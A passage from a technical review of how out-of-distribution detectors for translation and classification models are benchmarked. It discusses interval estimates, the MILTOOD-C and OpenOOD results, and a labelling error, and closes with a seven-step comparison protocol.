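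Estimating performance on new shifts requires treating each shift as a single observation. The projection's lead over the Mahalanobis distance on LOFTER's six language pairs is 0.18, 0.16, 0.07, 0.05, −0.01 and −0.05, averaging 0.067. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.091, so the standard error of their average is $0.091/\sqrt{6} = 0.037$. Sampling error from the sentences contributes only about 0.003 of that.

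One can also bootstrap the six differences by drawing six at random with replacement, averaging them, and repeating. The 95% interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.13, which suggests a small lead for the projection. But bootstrap intervals from six observations are usually too narrow. The usual small-sample interval, based on the $t$ distribution, runs from −0.03 to 0.16, so the Mahalanobis distance could be slightly ahead.

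Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. The six pairs involve only three translation models, and three of the pairs use the same Spanish sentences as normal input, so any unusual sentences in that set would affect all three results. The pairs are also a convenience sample rather than a random selection from the world's languages, and an interval can't correct for that. It can still help judge whether LOFTER has enough pairs to support a ranking, and six are too few for this comparison.

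### What wider benchmarks add

The obvious remedy is to use more corpora. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) introduces MILTOOD-C, a benchmark for text classifiers with 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. It has over 186 pairs of IN and OOD datasets (180 according to another passage of the paper), and the classifiers choose among 2 to 150 classes. The benchmark leaves out language shifts because every detector handled them easily, which may not hold for languages as close as Spanish and Catalan.

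Detectors based on hidden states normally use the network's last layer, as the Mahalanobis distance does in LOFTER. Using MILTOOD-C, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues found that this layer was rarely the best and that the best layer varied with the OOD dataset. Choosing the best layer by AUROC would require OOD data, so they calculated a score at every layer and combined the scores using only the training data. With cosine similarity, this raised the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99. LOFTER's results for the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity may therefore underestimate how well detectors based on hidden states can perform. In their 2023 preprint, the researchers add that methods based on hidden layers tend to perform better but take more memory and computation.

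The 0.99 is the highest average among 21 combinations of scores and aggregation methods, and the lowest is 0.74. Luck alone can't explain a range that wide, but the top result still needs a test on datasets that weren't used to choose it. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues also found that one aggregation method, the isolation forest, improved all three of their basic scores over the last layer. It measures how easily random splits of the data separate an input from the rest. The isolation forest seems a safer choice for a new task than the overall winner, although its best averages are only 0.94.

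The reported spread makes the winning detector look riskier than its average suggests. Its false-positive rate at 95% recall is 0.02 ± 0.15. If the second number is a standard deviation, it is close to the maximum possible. A quantity between 0 and 1 with average $m$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.14 for $m = 0.02$ and 0.16 for $m = 0.025$, the upper limit for an average that rounds to 0.02. Nearly every result must therefore be close to either 0% or 100%. On about one test in fifty, the detector has to flag almost all normal input to catch 95% of the OOD text. The AUROC of 0.99 ± 0.07 fits this pattern, because 2% of results at chance and the rest perfect would produce the same figures. A list of those failures would help someone choosing a detector more than a more precise average would.

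MILTOOD-C's 186 pairs also amount to far fewer than 186 independent shifts, because each of the 27 datasets can appear in many pairs. If a detector does poorly on one set of film reviews, that may lower a dozen results. A bootstrap should therefore resample datasets and use all the pairs they form.

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares about 40 methods for image classifiers, and its main finding is that no method is best on every test. On ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection, a method called ASH has a near-shift AUROC of 78.2%, against 71.1% for nearest-neighbour distance. On CIFAR-10, ASH gets 75.3% and nearest-neighbour distance gets 90.6%. Averaging the two tests would favour nearest-neighbour distance, even though it is the worse choice for ImageNet-1K.

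Zhang and colleagues handled unequal information much as LOFTER does. They grouped methods by whether they add a detector to a finished model, retrain the model, or train on example outliers, and marked the best result in each group. They also trained most models three times. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance's near-shift AUROC has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across the three runs, larger than many differences between published methods. LOFTER uses one ready-made model per language, so its results include no estimate of this variation.

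Part of the *OpenOOD* design is circular. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues labelled datasets near or far by how well the detectors did on them. This is a reasonable way to label difficulty, but it means the lower scores on near datasets aren't evidence that similarity makes detection harder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure similarity separately, using CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors. Their detector rankings change with distance and with the type of classifier, so a benchmark that tests one model at one distance can't show which detector is best in general.

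The journal version of *OpenOOD v1.5* appeared in October 2024. The *OpenOOD* repository still listed 1.5 as its latest release in June 2026, although it had added more methods.

More corpora don't help if their labels are wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a labelling mistake in its own experiments. To build a difficult near shift, the researchers had labelled one class as OOD because it resembled the normal classes, but the model had been trained on that class. The detector correctly gave it low anomaly scores, so its AUROC was 0.326. When the researchers trained new models without the class, the AUROC on it rose to 0.911. The check used 35 newly fine-tuned models and covered both documents and plain text.

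This is the strongest evidence so far that training overlap can make a good detector look worse than chance. It also supports retraining translation models without medical or parliamentary text before labelling that text as OOD. The paper also reports that its own detector did no better than a plain baseline and often performed worse than an off-the-shelf isolation forest.

### A protocol for comparing detectors

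A researcher comparing detectors for translation or dialogue could follow these steps:

1. **Fix the test.** Choose the models, IN corpora and shifts before seeing any scores. Check the OOD corpora against the training data, and remove or retrain where they overlap.
2. **List the requirements.** For each detector, record its access to probabilities and hidden states, its reference and background text, any extra network, and its preparation and running time. Give all reference-based detectors the same reference sentences.
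3. **Tune elsewhere.** Choose settings, layers and versions on separate shifts, preferably with a different model and IN corpus. Allow each method the same number of attempts, then enter one version of it in the test.
4. **Use the same model.** If a detector needs a fine-tuned model, run all the others on that model as well as on the original.
5. **Publish each shift separately.** Report AUROC, false-positive rates and the effect on output quality, and release the individual scores with the script that makes the tables.
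6. **Summarise within each scenario.** Give the average and the worst result, count repeated corpora once, and repeat the calculation without the shifts that most detectors solve.
7. **Calculate two intervals.** Use a paired bootstrap over sentences or documents for each shift, and treat whole shifts as the observations when making claims about new ones. Call two detectors tied when the interval for their difference includes zero.
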